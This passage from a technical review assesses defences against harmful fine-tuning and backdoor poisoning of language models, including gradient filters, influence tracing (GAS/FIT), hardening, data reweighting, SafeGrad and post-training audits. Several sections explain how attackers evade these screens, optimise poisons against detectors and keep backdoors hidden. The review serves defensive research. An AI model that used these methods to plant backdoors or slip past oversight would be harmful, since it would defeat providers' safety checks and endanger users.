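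With 3% poisoned data, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. The researchers traced this to poisons that had zero gradient because the first model classified them correctly. Those poisons produced large gradients only after Sever had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six unusually effective attacks. A provider that scores an upload once, before training, would have no later rounds to find such examples.

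In a separate test on drug-discovery data, Sever's error stayed relatively small even though the researchers tuned the attack to increase it. They only adjusted the settings of a fixed method, so a more flexible attacker might have come closer to the theoretical limit.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem applies to models with complicated loss functions, including neural networks, but its conditions are hard to check for a language model. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the conditions hold given enough examples, and the number required grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An upload of 1,000 examples falls far short, even for a small adapter with a million parameters. The conditions might still hold with less data, but their result does not guarantee that they will.

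The variance σ² may also be large if a customer's file mixes essays with one-word labels, since short answers tend to have much larger gradients. The bound would then be loose, and the filter might remove the one-word labels first.

More fundamentally, the theorem protects only the average loss on honest data. A backdoor hardly affects this average, because honest data almost never contain the trigger. Tran and colleagues tried related methods from robust statistics on their backdoored pictures, but the methods could not reliably detect the poisons. Similarly, if a customer's honest task is sorting support tickets, a model can do it very well and yet no longer refuse harmful requests.

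### A guarantee for filters on gradient norm

van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, proved a guarantee for a filter that uses only gradient size. The learner receives T examples one at a time, of which at most k are outliers. The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient norms so far and skips any example whose norm is more than twice the smallest number on the list. Since at most k of the k + 1 entries can come from outliers, at least one must be honest. The filter therefore never passes a gradient longer than 2G, where G is the largest honest norm.

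The guarantee concerns regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters, counted only on the honest examples. For convex losses, the regret is at most

B_T(2G) + 4DG(k + 1)

B_T(2G) is the regret bound of the underlying learning method when no gradient exceeds 2G, and D is the width of the region in which the parameters can move. Low-norm poisons all pass the filter, and the second term bounds the harm they can do at about 4DG of regret per outlier. Van Erven and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid regret proportional to k, since some sequences force a regret of at least DGk/4.

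With 1,000 examples and 10 outliers, the second term is 44DG, which is small when spread over the whole run. With 500 outliers, it is about 2,000DG, which is too large to be informative because the regret on the 500 honest examples can never exceed 500DG, however badly the learner does. The bound stops being informative once outliers make up about 20% of the data.

More data does not solve the problem if outliers remain the same fraction of it. Suppose a fraction ε of the gradients equal +G, the same fraction equal −G, and the rest are zero. The best parameters lie in one direction if the +G examples are the outliers and in the opposite direction if the −G examples are. The data are identical in both cases, so no filter can determine which examples are the outliers.

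### When the customer wrote the whole upload

Both guarantees assume that most of the data is clean, so they don't apply when a customer fills most of the file with harmful examples.

Sever's scores show how the protection breaks down. Suppose the average harmful and harmless gradients are a distance d apart along v, and a fraction ε of the examples is harmful. After centring, a typical harmful example lies (1 − ε)d from zero and a typical harmless one lies εd from zero. The ratio of their scores is

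((1 − ε) / ε)²

At ε = 5%, harmful examples score 361 times as high as harmless ones. At 50%, the scores are equal. At 60%, harmless examples score 2.25 times as high, so Sever would remove them first. In a wholly harmful file, the push that all examples share is the average gradient, which step 2 subtracts. Any remaining scores reflect only differences among the harmful examples.

Most tests of backdoor defences have used poisoning rates well below these. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier research focused on rates of 5% or less because it assumed an attacker with access to a small part of the data. The paper argues that defences must also work when a malicious model builder poisons most or all of it. A fine-tuning customer lacks a builder's control over the model but can choose the data just as freely.

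### Mixing in trusted data

A provider could restore a trusted majority by adding its own examples. To reduce 1,000 harmful examples to 1% of the training data, it would need to add 99,000 trusted ones, which would make training about 100 times as long. For an upload of 50 harmful examples, it would need 4,950.

The theorem would then technically apply, with the provider's data as the honest distribution and the customer's whole file as the possible corruption. But the bound limits the influence of any 1% of the data, and an honest customer's file would also be 1%. If that customer wanted the model to learn private billing codes, for example, those examples would be unlike the provider's data, and Sever might remove them first. Customers pay for fine-tuning so that a small amount of their data will change the model, and a guarantee that it cannot would defeat the purpose.

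### Counts instead of fractions

Dilution may not stop the attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

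The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

This matters for any bound that depends on the fraction of poisoned data. With m poisons among n examples, the error term in Sever's theorem is proportional to σ√(m/n). For 250 poisons, σ√(m/n) falls from 0.5σ when n is 1,000 to 0.05σ when n is 100,000, so the guarantee appears ten times as strong. Yet in experiments by Souly and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely affected the backdoor. These results are consistent because average loss on honest data can stay low while the model learns what to do after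 a trigger. The guarantee still requires a small corruption fraction, but meeting that condition doesn't protect against this kind of attack.

The required number varies by behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent use a tool secretly, in 161 training runs on the open model Qwen3-4B. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. The model never learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested more complex behaviour planted during initial training. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of all training. Each setting had only one run, so this is weak evidence of a limit.

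Clean data can even help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, benign examples kept the backdoor hidden. When they were at least as numerous as the poisons, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the prompt mentions a particular name. Training on the poisoned examples alone produced German answers 0% of the time, but adding 100,000 clean examples raised the rate to 72.0%. In a test with the total number of examples fixed, the backdoor was strongest at intermediate shares of poison, so a provider cannot assume that adding a little more clean data will make an upload safer.

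The type of trusted data seems to matter more than the amount. In tests by Guan and colleagues, explicit refusals worked better than neutral answers. Refusals directly oppose the harmful behaviour, while neutral answers only lower the share of harmful examples in the file. Ordinary refusals might still fail against a backdoor, because they teach the model what to do when the trigger is absent.

The near-constant number of poisoned examples an attack needs also makes recall harder to interpret. Suppose 250 poisoned examples are enough to plant a behaviour and 100 are not. A screen with 75% recall would stop an attacker who uploads 400, since 100 would remain, but not one who uploads 1,000, since 250 would remain. To leave only 100, the screen would need 90% recall if the attacker uploads 1,000 and 98% if the attacker uploads 5,000.

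## Ignoring gradient size: renormalized influence

Sever and similar filters search a whole dataset for examples that stand out. A defender can also start from a suspicious output and trace it back to the training examples that caused it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, built a method that does this using only gradient directions. The method kept most of its accuracy when they optimised poisons to evade it.

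### The low-loss penalty

An influence estimator scores how much each training example contributed to one output of a trained model. Many estimators rely on the dot product of their two gradients. An estimator called TracInCP adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For a training example z and a test input t, the score is

TracInCP(z, t) = Σ_c (η_c / b) g_z · g_t

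where c runs over the checkpoints, η_c is the learning rate at each one, b is the number of examples in a training batch, and both gradients are computed at checkpoint c.

A dot product grows with the length of g_z, and that length shrinks as the model learns z. Examples that the model already predicts confidently therefore get low influence scores, regardless of what it learned from them. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

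Poisons are especially likely to benefit, because they teach the model the same thing. After the model has learned from some of them, it fits the rest easily, and all of their gradients become short. Suppose the test input has the gradient (1, 0), and compare two training examples:

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, poorly fitted | (7, 24) | 25 | 7 | 0.28 |
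| Poisoned, already learned | (0.24, 0.07) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The dot product scores the clean example about 29 times as high as the poison, although the poison's gradient points almost exactly along the test gradient. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size and ranks the poison first. Thirty such poisons would have a combined dot product of 7.2, more than the clean example's, but each would still rank far below it by dot product.

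### Handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the penalty with a deliberately easy problem. They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros split new handwritten digits almost evenly between the two classes. Those trained with the zeros classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 examples clearly caused the behaviour.

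The standard estimators still failed to rank the zeros consistently among the five most influential examples. During training, the loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and gradient length closely followed loss. The researchers then renormalized each estimator by dividing every gradient by its length. This improved detection, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, by up to 25 times and put zeros in all of the top five places. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also reports that standard influence functions fail to identify poisons accurately in deep networks.

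The best method in this test was renormalized TracInCP, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(z, t) = Σ_c (η_c / b) cos(g_z, g_t)

Dividing by the length of the test gradient also prevents one checkpoint from dominating the sum. The researchers then tested GAS on four published attacks with a known target, meaning the input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, as a range of averages across the versions of each attack. A random ranking would score below 0.02 in every case.

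| Attack | Poisons | Clean examples | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 | 3,000 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 9,850 | 0.26–0.81 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Film-review poisoning | 50 | 67,349 | 0.01–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Image poisoning | 50 | 24,950 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.85–0.96 |

The film-review test used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify reviews as positive or negative. Of the four tests, it is the closest to screening a fine-tuning upload, and it is also where removing gradient length helped most.

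### Finding the target

A defender usually doesn't know which input the attacker is targeting, so Hammoudeh and Lowd's system, FIT, searches a set of test inputs for any with an unusual group of influential training examples. The GAS scores of the training data roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, but for a target, the poisons form a separate cluster at the high end.

For each test input, FIT measures how far each training example's score lies above the median, relative to the typical spread of the scores. It then takes the κ-th largest result, with κ usually set to 10, and flags the test inputs where this is highest as likely targets. One or two odd training examples therefore can't get a test input flagged, but an attack with fewer than κ poisons is also much harder to detect. In the image-poisoning test, FIT ranked the one target above 450 other images about three times out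 of four.

Once FIT has a target, it removes the most influential training examples, retrains the model and repeats until the model's answer changes. The attack's success rate on that target is therefore zero, so the effect on other inputs is more informative. Cleaning the training data using one target reduced the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7% and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

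### The adaptive test

Hammoudeh and Lowd chose the image-poisoning attack for their main adaptive test because their method had done worst against it. The attack slightly alters correctly labelled pictures so that the network's internal features for them surround the target's. The network then tends to give the target the same label as the altered pictures.

The attacker knew how GAS works, the network's design, its training settings, its pretrained parameters and all the clean training data. They did not know the random seed, which determines the order of the training data and any randomly initialised parameters. The paper calls this a gray-box attacker. Without the seed, the attacker could not reproduce the exact checkpoints at which the defender would compute GAS, so they had to estimate the score from their own training run.

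The adapted attack minimised a sum of two terms:

attack loss + λ · estimated GAS

The first term makes the poisons work, the second makes them look less influential on the target, and λ sets the balance between the two. When λ = 0, the attacker ignores the defence.

| λ | Attack success before any clean-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 63.1% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd used λ = 0.01, the largest value that did not significantly reduce the attack's success. The score for finding the poisons fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for finding the target fell from 0.86 to 0.78. On average, the target's rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. When the target was known, the clean-up corrected the model's answer while removing about 0.05% of the clean data. It removed between 17.5% and 85% of the poisons, depending on the pair of classes, so many poisons could remain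 without changing the target's label.

A plausible reason the attacker gained so little is that the poisons work by resembling the target in the network's features, and those features shape the gradients. Hiding the similarity therefore tends to weaken the attack, which fits the collapse at λ = 0.1. This experiment is better evidence than GradSentry's dilution test because the attacker optimised the poisons against the score itself.

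However, the attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Optimising against cosines took at least 12 times as much graphics memory, so the researchers, whose chips had only 11.5 gigabytes, had to use 40 poisons instead of 50 and estimate GAS from four checkpoints. These limits alone reduced the attack's success from 77.9% to 64.3%. Detection also fell more with these limits than with the optimisation, as GAS averaged about 0.90 against the full-strength attack and scored 0.73 against the reduced one at λ = 0. An attacker with modern chips could use more checkpoints and might find poisons that are both effective and harder to detect. The results also varied considerably, and in one of the four class pairs GAS found the optimised poisons slightly more easily than the ordinary ones.

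In a simpler test, the attacker used a fixed backdoor trigger but chose which pictures to put it on. From 2,000 candidates, they took the 150 that looked least influential on their own model. This time they also knew the random starting parameters. The score for finding the poisons fell from 0.997 to between 0.925 and 0.940.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did not run an adaptive test on text. They reasoned that an attacker who can only swap words, as in the film-review attack, has less flexibility than one who can adjust pixels. A fine-tuning customer, however, is not limited to swapping words.

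### Turning the clean-up against the defender

An attacker can also try to use the defence itself to damage the model. In another experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd planted a backdoor that made cars look like dogs to the model, then put the trigger on pictures of real dogs. The model classified these pictures correctly and with extra confidence, but the poisons still had unusually high influence on them. If FIT wrongly flagged such a picture as a target, it would keep deleting training data until the model misclassified the picture.

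When this happened, the GAS version of the clean-up deleted between 34% and 51% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by 12 to 21 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a false identification was possible for 5% to 20% of these pictures, depending on the trigger, and an attacker could keep trying. They suggest limiting how much data the system may delete before a person investigates. A provider that wrote its own test prompts would be less exposed, because the customer could not insert a trigger into those prompts.

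### Later attacks on influence scores

Developers have proposed using influence scores to decide how much to pay people for training data, which gives suppliers a reason to inflate their scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*. Their Outlier Attack makes small changes to real examples so that the model predicts them badly, which makes their gradients larger. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker supplied about 1% of the data, and the attack raised their share of the payments from 0.98% to 6.31%. Poisoned examples that the model has already learned can escape notice for the opposite reason, because their low loss makes their gradients small. A score that ignored gradient size should therefore be less vulnerable to the Outlier Attack.

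Their other method, the Shadow Attack, directly targets gradient similarity. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data and alters the examples to increase their dot products with likely test inputs. This raised payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times their original level. The attack worked almost as well when the substitute had a different architecture from the real model, so keeping a model's weights secret may not stop an attacker from manipulating its influence scores.

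*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to federated learning. The attacker generates synthetic training examples that cover classes missing from its own data and whose gradients match a benign update in both direction and length. This raised the attacker's measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy or triggering defences that compare updates. The attacker can evidently control direction and length together, although these examples did not have to teach the model anything harmful.

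An attacker who trains the model has even more control. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) left the data unchanged and altered a simple image classifier's parameters until a chosen training example ranked as the most influential. This worked for 64% to 88% of the examples they tried, and the classifier lost no more than three percentage points of accuracy. A customer who controls the training loop might be able to do this, unlike one who only uploads a file.

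All three papers study attackers who want particular data to look more influential. A poisoner wants the poisoned data to look less influential, and must also keep it effective.

### What a provider could use before training

GAS traces the influence behind a finished model's answers, so it needs checkpoints from the training run, a set of test inputs, and the model's answers to them. When a customer's file arrives, the provider has only the starting model. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured how well GAS found poisons with one checkpoint at a time, when the target and its wrong label were already known.

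| Attack | Starting model only | Several checkpoints | Final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review poisoning | 0.28–0.79 | 0.998–1.00 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Image poisoning | 0.77–0.91 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.60–0.84 |
| Image backdoor | 0.04–0.05 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.86–1.00 |

The image-backdoor model started from random parameters, so its low first score is weak evidence about fine-tuning. The other two models started from pretrained parameters. For them, the starting checkpoint alone was useful but clearly worse than the full set of checkpoints, especially on text.

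A provider could supply the missing answers by pairing a fixed set of dangerous prompts with compliant responses. GAS computed before training would then amount to the cosine comparison with unsafe answers that DATE-LM tested on language-model data. Scoring before training would also remove the protection of the unknown seed, since an attacker with the starting model's weights could compute its gradients exactly. In the adaptive test, poisons optimised against GAS were no harder to detect from the starting model, but the attacker had targeted checkpoints from across training, not just that one.

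### What a provider could use after training

After training, the provider could give the finished model the dangerous prompts and save the answers in which it complies. Those answers are the targets, so the provider doesn't need FIT's search for them. GAS could then rank the customer's examples by their influence on those answers. Like RepT, GAS would mainly help explain a failure already found, for instance to an honest customer who needs to know which examples to delete.

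The provider must also decide which part of an answer to trace. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several options for finding backdoored examples with language models. Gradient similarity scored 0.095 when it used the loss on the whole response, slightly below the 0.105 for random ranking. It scored 0.296 when it used the margin by which the model preferred its chosen answer. Gradient norm scored 0.118. For harmful fine-tuning, the equivalent margin might be the model's preference for complying over refusing.

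The computation would be substantial but probably feasible. With RoBERTa and 67,399 reviews, GAS took about two and a half hours per test input on one old Nvidia K80 chip, even with computation shared across several inputs. Running it on 1,000 uploaded examples and an 8-billion-parameter model would take a similar amount of computation for the same number of checkpoints, because the model is 64 times as large and the dataset 67 times smaller. Newer chips would be much faster, but the provider would have to repeat part of the calculation for every prompt it wanted to trace.

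FIT's method of choosing what to delete relies on poisons being rare. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that it may fail when poisons make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because their influence is too common to count as an anomaly. If the whole file were harmful, the provider would need a fixed threshold, or could reject the job because the model had failed its test prompts.

Backdoors are harder to trace, because fixed prompts without the trigger may produce no harmful answer to start from.

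## Fine-tuning defences tested by attackers who know them

Most well-informed attackers have targeted image classifiers, federated learning or simple linear models, and there is less evidence on language models. GradSentry's dilution test gave the attacker full knowledge of a gradient screen but kept the malicious output fixed. Researchers have tested some other defences against harmful fine-tuning more severely, and a gradient screen would have to survive similar tests.

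### Data filters that had a description of the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers so that models trained on it developed a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The poison survived 11 defences that work on the data alone. One of these was a control that removed examples at random, but others had help that no real provider would have. In one, a language model judged each example after being given a full description of the attack and its target. Another was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison, which picked the right one of five classes only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

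None of the 11 defences used gradients, so the result does not show whether gradient screens work. The four most similar defences, which included spectral signatures and SPECTRE, looked for outliers among numerical representations of the text. Those representations came from a separate sentence-embedding model, so they described the text rather than its effect on the model being trained. Every example in the main experiments was also poisoned, so these filters had no unusual minority to find.

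A gradient screen has one advantage here, because data can change a model only through its gradients. But the change may be spread across too many examples for any single one to stand out. Suppose poisoned examples score 0.05 standard deviations higher than clean ones on some measure of direction. The AUC for single examples would be about 0.51, too close to chance to be useful, but the average over 1,000 examples would be about 1.6 standard errors above the clean average. To detect this, a provider would have to choose the right direction beforehand and know the normal average for that kind of file. A direction based on a reference set of dangerous answers would probably miss an unrelated trait, such as a fondness for Catholicism.

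*Phantom Transfer* planted an attitude and did not remove refusals, so it is not a direct test of harmful fine-tuning either. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding defences that examine the model's internals and auditing the finished model. Their audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the hidden attitude appeared only after a password.

### Hardening the model in advance

A provider can also try to make the model resistant to harmful fine-tuning before any customer uploads data. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 such defences. Some try to stop harmful training from making progress, while others let it progress but make the model's general ability collapse as a result. The original evaluations mostly used a fixed attack that was not adapted to the defence. When Zloczower and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences, every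 defence they evaluated failed. They argue that these methods hide or misdirect the path to harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

Their attackers held the model's weights and chose the data, the training objective and the optimiser. A customer who can only upload a file controls just the data, so the failures don't show that such a customer could defeat the same defences. The failures are more relevant to models with public weights and to services such as Tinker, where customers control the training loop. Zloczower and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some hardened models broke after routine changes, such as shuffling the data differently or altering the learning-rate schedule. That finding matters even to providers who trust their customers, since most services let customers change a few settings.

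### How hardening could blind a norm screen

Two of the 15 defences, Booster and Antibody, act on the quantity that a norm screen measures. Booster, an earlier method from Huang's team, simulates one step of harmful training during safety training and penalises the resulting drop in harmful loss. If g is the gradient of the average loss L on the provider's harmful examples, and the simulated step has length ρ, the penalty is

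L(θ) − L(θ − ρ g / ‖g‖) ≈ ρ ‖g‖

For small steps, Booster approximately penalises the length of the harmful gradient. Antibody uses the same penalty but adjusts its strength during training. Nguyen and colleagues note that fixing the strength would give Booster's update.

Neither Booster nor Antibody was designed or tested alongside a gradient-norm screen, so their effect on one has to be inferred. The penalty applies to the average harmful gradient, which could be small even when individual gradients are large, because they can cancel. But Nguyen and colleagues found that, with Antibody, individual harmful examples have smaller gradients than benign ones. A screen that removed the examples with the largest gradients would therefore remove benign examples first, and its AUC would fall below 0.5. Removing those with the smallest gradients instead would be no better in practice, because examples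 that the model already answers well also have small gradients. Booster probably has a similar effect, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report per-example measurements for it.

Hardening might also make a directional screen less effective. If it removes most of the gradient component that harmful examples share, what remains may reflect topic or style. A provider could avoid this conflict between hardening and screening by using an ordinary copy of the model to screen data and fine-tuning the hardened copy. That would take more storage, and the scores would still have to be informative about the hardened copy, which has different weights.

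Hardening alone also weakens as harmful data accumulates, and the customer controls the size of the training file. Nguyen and colleagues tested Booster on Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data. The share of harmful responses was 1.6% after training on 500 examples and 44.5% after 2,500.

### Does keeping the weights secret help?

An attacker who lacks the provider's weights can prepare data on a public model, and the harm often carries over to other models. Examples that Guan and colleagues selected on Llama-2-7B-Chat weakened several other models, and the data in *Phantom Transfer* affected closed OpenAI models even when an open Google model had produced it.

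To beat a screen, though, the data must also receive a normal score on the provider's model, and the evidence on this is mixed. SafeTulu's filter improved larger models even though it computed every gradient on a small one. In Reddy and colleagues' insecure-code test, however, the ranking reversed when the harmful answers came from a different model. Secrecy should therefore make an attack less reliable but not impossible.

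The protection this gives depends on what the provider does with flagged examples. Suppose an attacker prepares 50 examples that all pass on a public model, but each has a 10% chance of being flagged on the real one. If the provider deletes flagged examples and trains on the rest, the attacker keeps about 45. If the provider rejects any upload with a flag, the attacker gets through about 0.5% of the time, but false flags would also shut out many honest customers.

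Allowing up to three flags per upload is a reasonable compromise. If flags are independent and the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, the provider would reject only about 0.2% of harmless 50-example uploads, and the attacker would get through about 25% of the time. If the public model were a closer match and only 5% of the attacker's examples were flagged, the attacker's success rate would rise to about 76%. In either case, an attacker who can upload repeatedly would need only a few attempts, so limiting attempts matters nearly as much as hiding the weights.

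### Giving suspect examples less weight

Instead of accepting or rejecting each example, a provider can train on all of them and reduce the influence of those that look harmful. Antibody does this in its second stage. For each prompt x, it compares the probability the model gives to the customer's answer y with the probability it gives to a generic refusal:

r = log [ p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) ]

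It applies a softmax to the scores in each batch to produce weights that add up to 1. If a batch has one harmless example with r = 3 and one harmful example with r = −2, their weights are about 0.993 and 0.007. On maths problems with 20% harmful data, hardening reduced the share of harmful responses from 23.9% to 13.0%, the weights reduced it further to 4.4%, and an extra refusal term in the safety training reduced it to 1.2%.

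The formula has two apparent weaknesses. First, as written, it adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a long answer scores lower than a short one of the same quality. Nguyen and colleagues assume for simplicity that answers have similar lengths. Second, the weights are relative, so in a batch of 16 equally harmful examples, each gets a weight of 1/16, as in ordinary training. The main experiments went up to 25% harmful data and did not test a wholly harmful file. Protection was also much weaker when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, with 24.2% of responses harmful, compared with 39.5% for the undefended model. Very high learning rates also defeated the method, which is a reason to cap them.

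Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, learn the weights during training. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler trains on the customer's examples and the provider's refusals together. At each step, the weight w_i of example i moves in proportion to

−s_i (ℓ_i − Σ_k s_k ℓ_k)

where ℓ_i is the example's loss and s_i is its current share of the total weight. An example with a loss above the weighted average loses influence, and one below the average gains it. With two examples of equal weight and losses of 1 and 5, the average is 3, so the first gains and the second loses. Because the refusals keep the model from learning to comply, harmful answers keep a high loss and their weights continue to fall. The method reads the loss and not any property of the example's gradient, so it is a relative of gradient screening, not an instance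 of it.

Hu and colleagues tested the scheduler on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 uploaded examples from a sentiment task. The table shows how often a moderation model judged responses to harmful requests to be unsafe.

| Harmful share of upload | Booster | Bayesian Data Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 25.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 75.9% | 1.5% |
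| 100% | 76.6% | 1.8% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between about 92% and 94%. These are among the strongest results for any defence against largely harmful uploads. But the scheduler's weights are also relative, so they cannot explain the result when the upload is 100% harmful and there are no harmless examples to favour. The researchers used 5,000 refusals instead of 1,000 for that test, and the refusals probably account for most of the result.

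The word "adaptive" in the title describes the defence, which adjusts to each dataset. Hu and colleagues tested it against harmful data from other sources and a published attack that manipulates the prompt, and harmful responses stayed below 2% in both cases. Neither attack was designed with the defence's weights in mind. Koh and colleagues' attacks defeated a loss-based filter in much simpler models, so testing similar attacks on language models would be worthwhile. The defence could also disadvantage honest customers whose material is unfamiliar to the model, because the loss on such material is high at first. The scheduler did not lower accuracy on the news, maths and instruction tasks tested, but those tasks are fairly conventional.

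### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, edit the gradient itself. At each training step, their method computes one gradient g_u on a batch of the customer's data and another, g_s, on a batch of the provider's safety data. If the two have a negative dot product, a step that helps the customer's task would make the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

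g_u′ = g_u − [ (g_u · g_s) / ‖g_s‖² ] g_s

For example, if g_u is (3, −4) and g_s is (0, 1), the dot product is −4 and the edited gradient is (3, 0). The method keeps the part of the customer's update at right angles to the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient, so each step actively maintains safety.

When 5% to 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, an average of 4.0% of the open model Gemma-3-4B's responses were harmful with the defence, compared with 49.4% without it. Accuracy on the customer's sentiment task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. The full method used nearly four times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, measured as memory multiplied by time.

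The conflict SafeGrad removes is surprisingly small. Yi and colleagues report the average cosine between the two gradients for uploads with different proportions of harmful data.

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

At a cosine of −0.16, removing the conflicting part shortens the gradient by only about 1.3%, so almost all of the update from a wholly harmful file would remain. Much of the protection may therefore come from adding the safety gradient, but a comparison at 20% harmful data suggests both steps matter. Simply mixing refusals into the customer's data left 32.7% harmful responses. SafeGrad left 11.7% when it used the same kind of refusal data, and 4.4% when it instead trained the model to match the original model's full set of token probabilities on harmful prompts.

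Those cosines could also be used to screen whole uploads, since they fall steadily as the harmful share rises. But the averages don't show how much honest users' uploads vary, and the cosine falls by only 0.07 when a quarter of the file is harmful. He and colleagues found differences of a similar size between harmless lists and random harmless examples.

SafeGrad has not been tested against an adaptive attacker. It protects only behaviour that the safety data covers. A backdoor with an unknown trigger, for example, might produce no conflict on the provider's prompts, and SafeGrad would then leave the gradient unchanged. The guarantee that an edited gradient does not reduce safety applies to a small step in exactly the direction of that gradient, but the optimiser in these experiments alters the direction by rescaling each parameter's change separately.

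### Checking the finished model

After training, a provider can examine the model itself, which gives it evidence that screening the upload cannot. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent from Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read the customer's data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run safety tests adapted to what it finds in the data, and write code. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of 13 models, eight fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned harmlessly. The table gives the share of audits of attacked models that the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

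| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data, questions to both models and adapted tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile because it depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false positive rate. Allowing none cuts detection with the same tools to 6.2%. Those 100 audits also covered only five different models. A more stable design had a supervising agent review ten separate audits. Using only the data and questions put to both models, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

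Some of the false alarms were reasonable, because harmless fine-tuning had slightly weakened the model's refusals. A provider that wants to block unsafe models regardless of intent might count these as successes.

Egler and colleagues tested adaptive attacks informally. They tried to distract the agent with misleading material in the data and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also suggest giving the agent tools for inspecting the model's internals. A gradient score could be one such tool. The agent can read only some of a large file in detail, and it could use the score to choose which examples to read first, even if the score were too inaccurate to justify rejecting uploads.

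### CANARY: comparing activations before and after

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, looks for harmful fine-tuning in the model's activations. The method gives 10 to 30 ordinary prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of activations h from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, then removes features associated with writing style. The score is the squared length of what remains:

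S(x) = ‖ filtered( h_tuned(x) − h_base(x) ) ‖²

A high score means fine-tuning has changed the model's internal processing in ways the style features don't account for. The prompts need no labels, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical data and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. CANARY's AUC was 1.000 at every harmful share from 1% to 20%, while the comparison method's outputs contained harmful text only at shares of 7.5% and above. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens left the AUC near 0.5, so the score did not rise after just any fine-tuning. The alarm threshold was two standard deviations above the average for clean models, which gives a false positive rate of about 2.3% if clean scores follow a bell curve. That rate is calculated from the threshold rather than measured on a varied set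 of customers. With 9,990 honest uploads and 10 harmful ones, it would produce about 230 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

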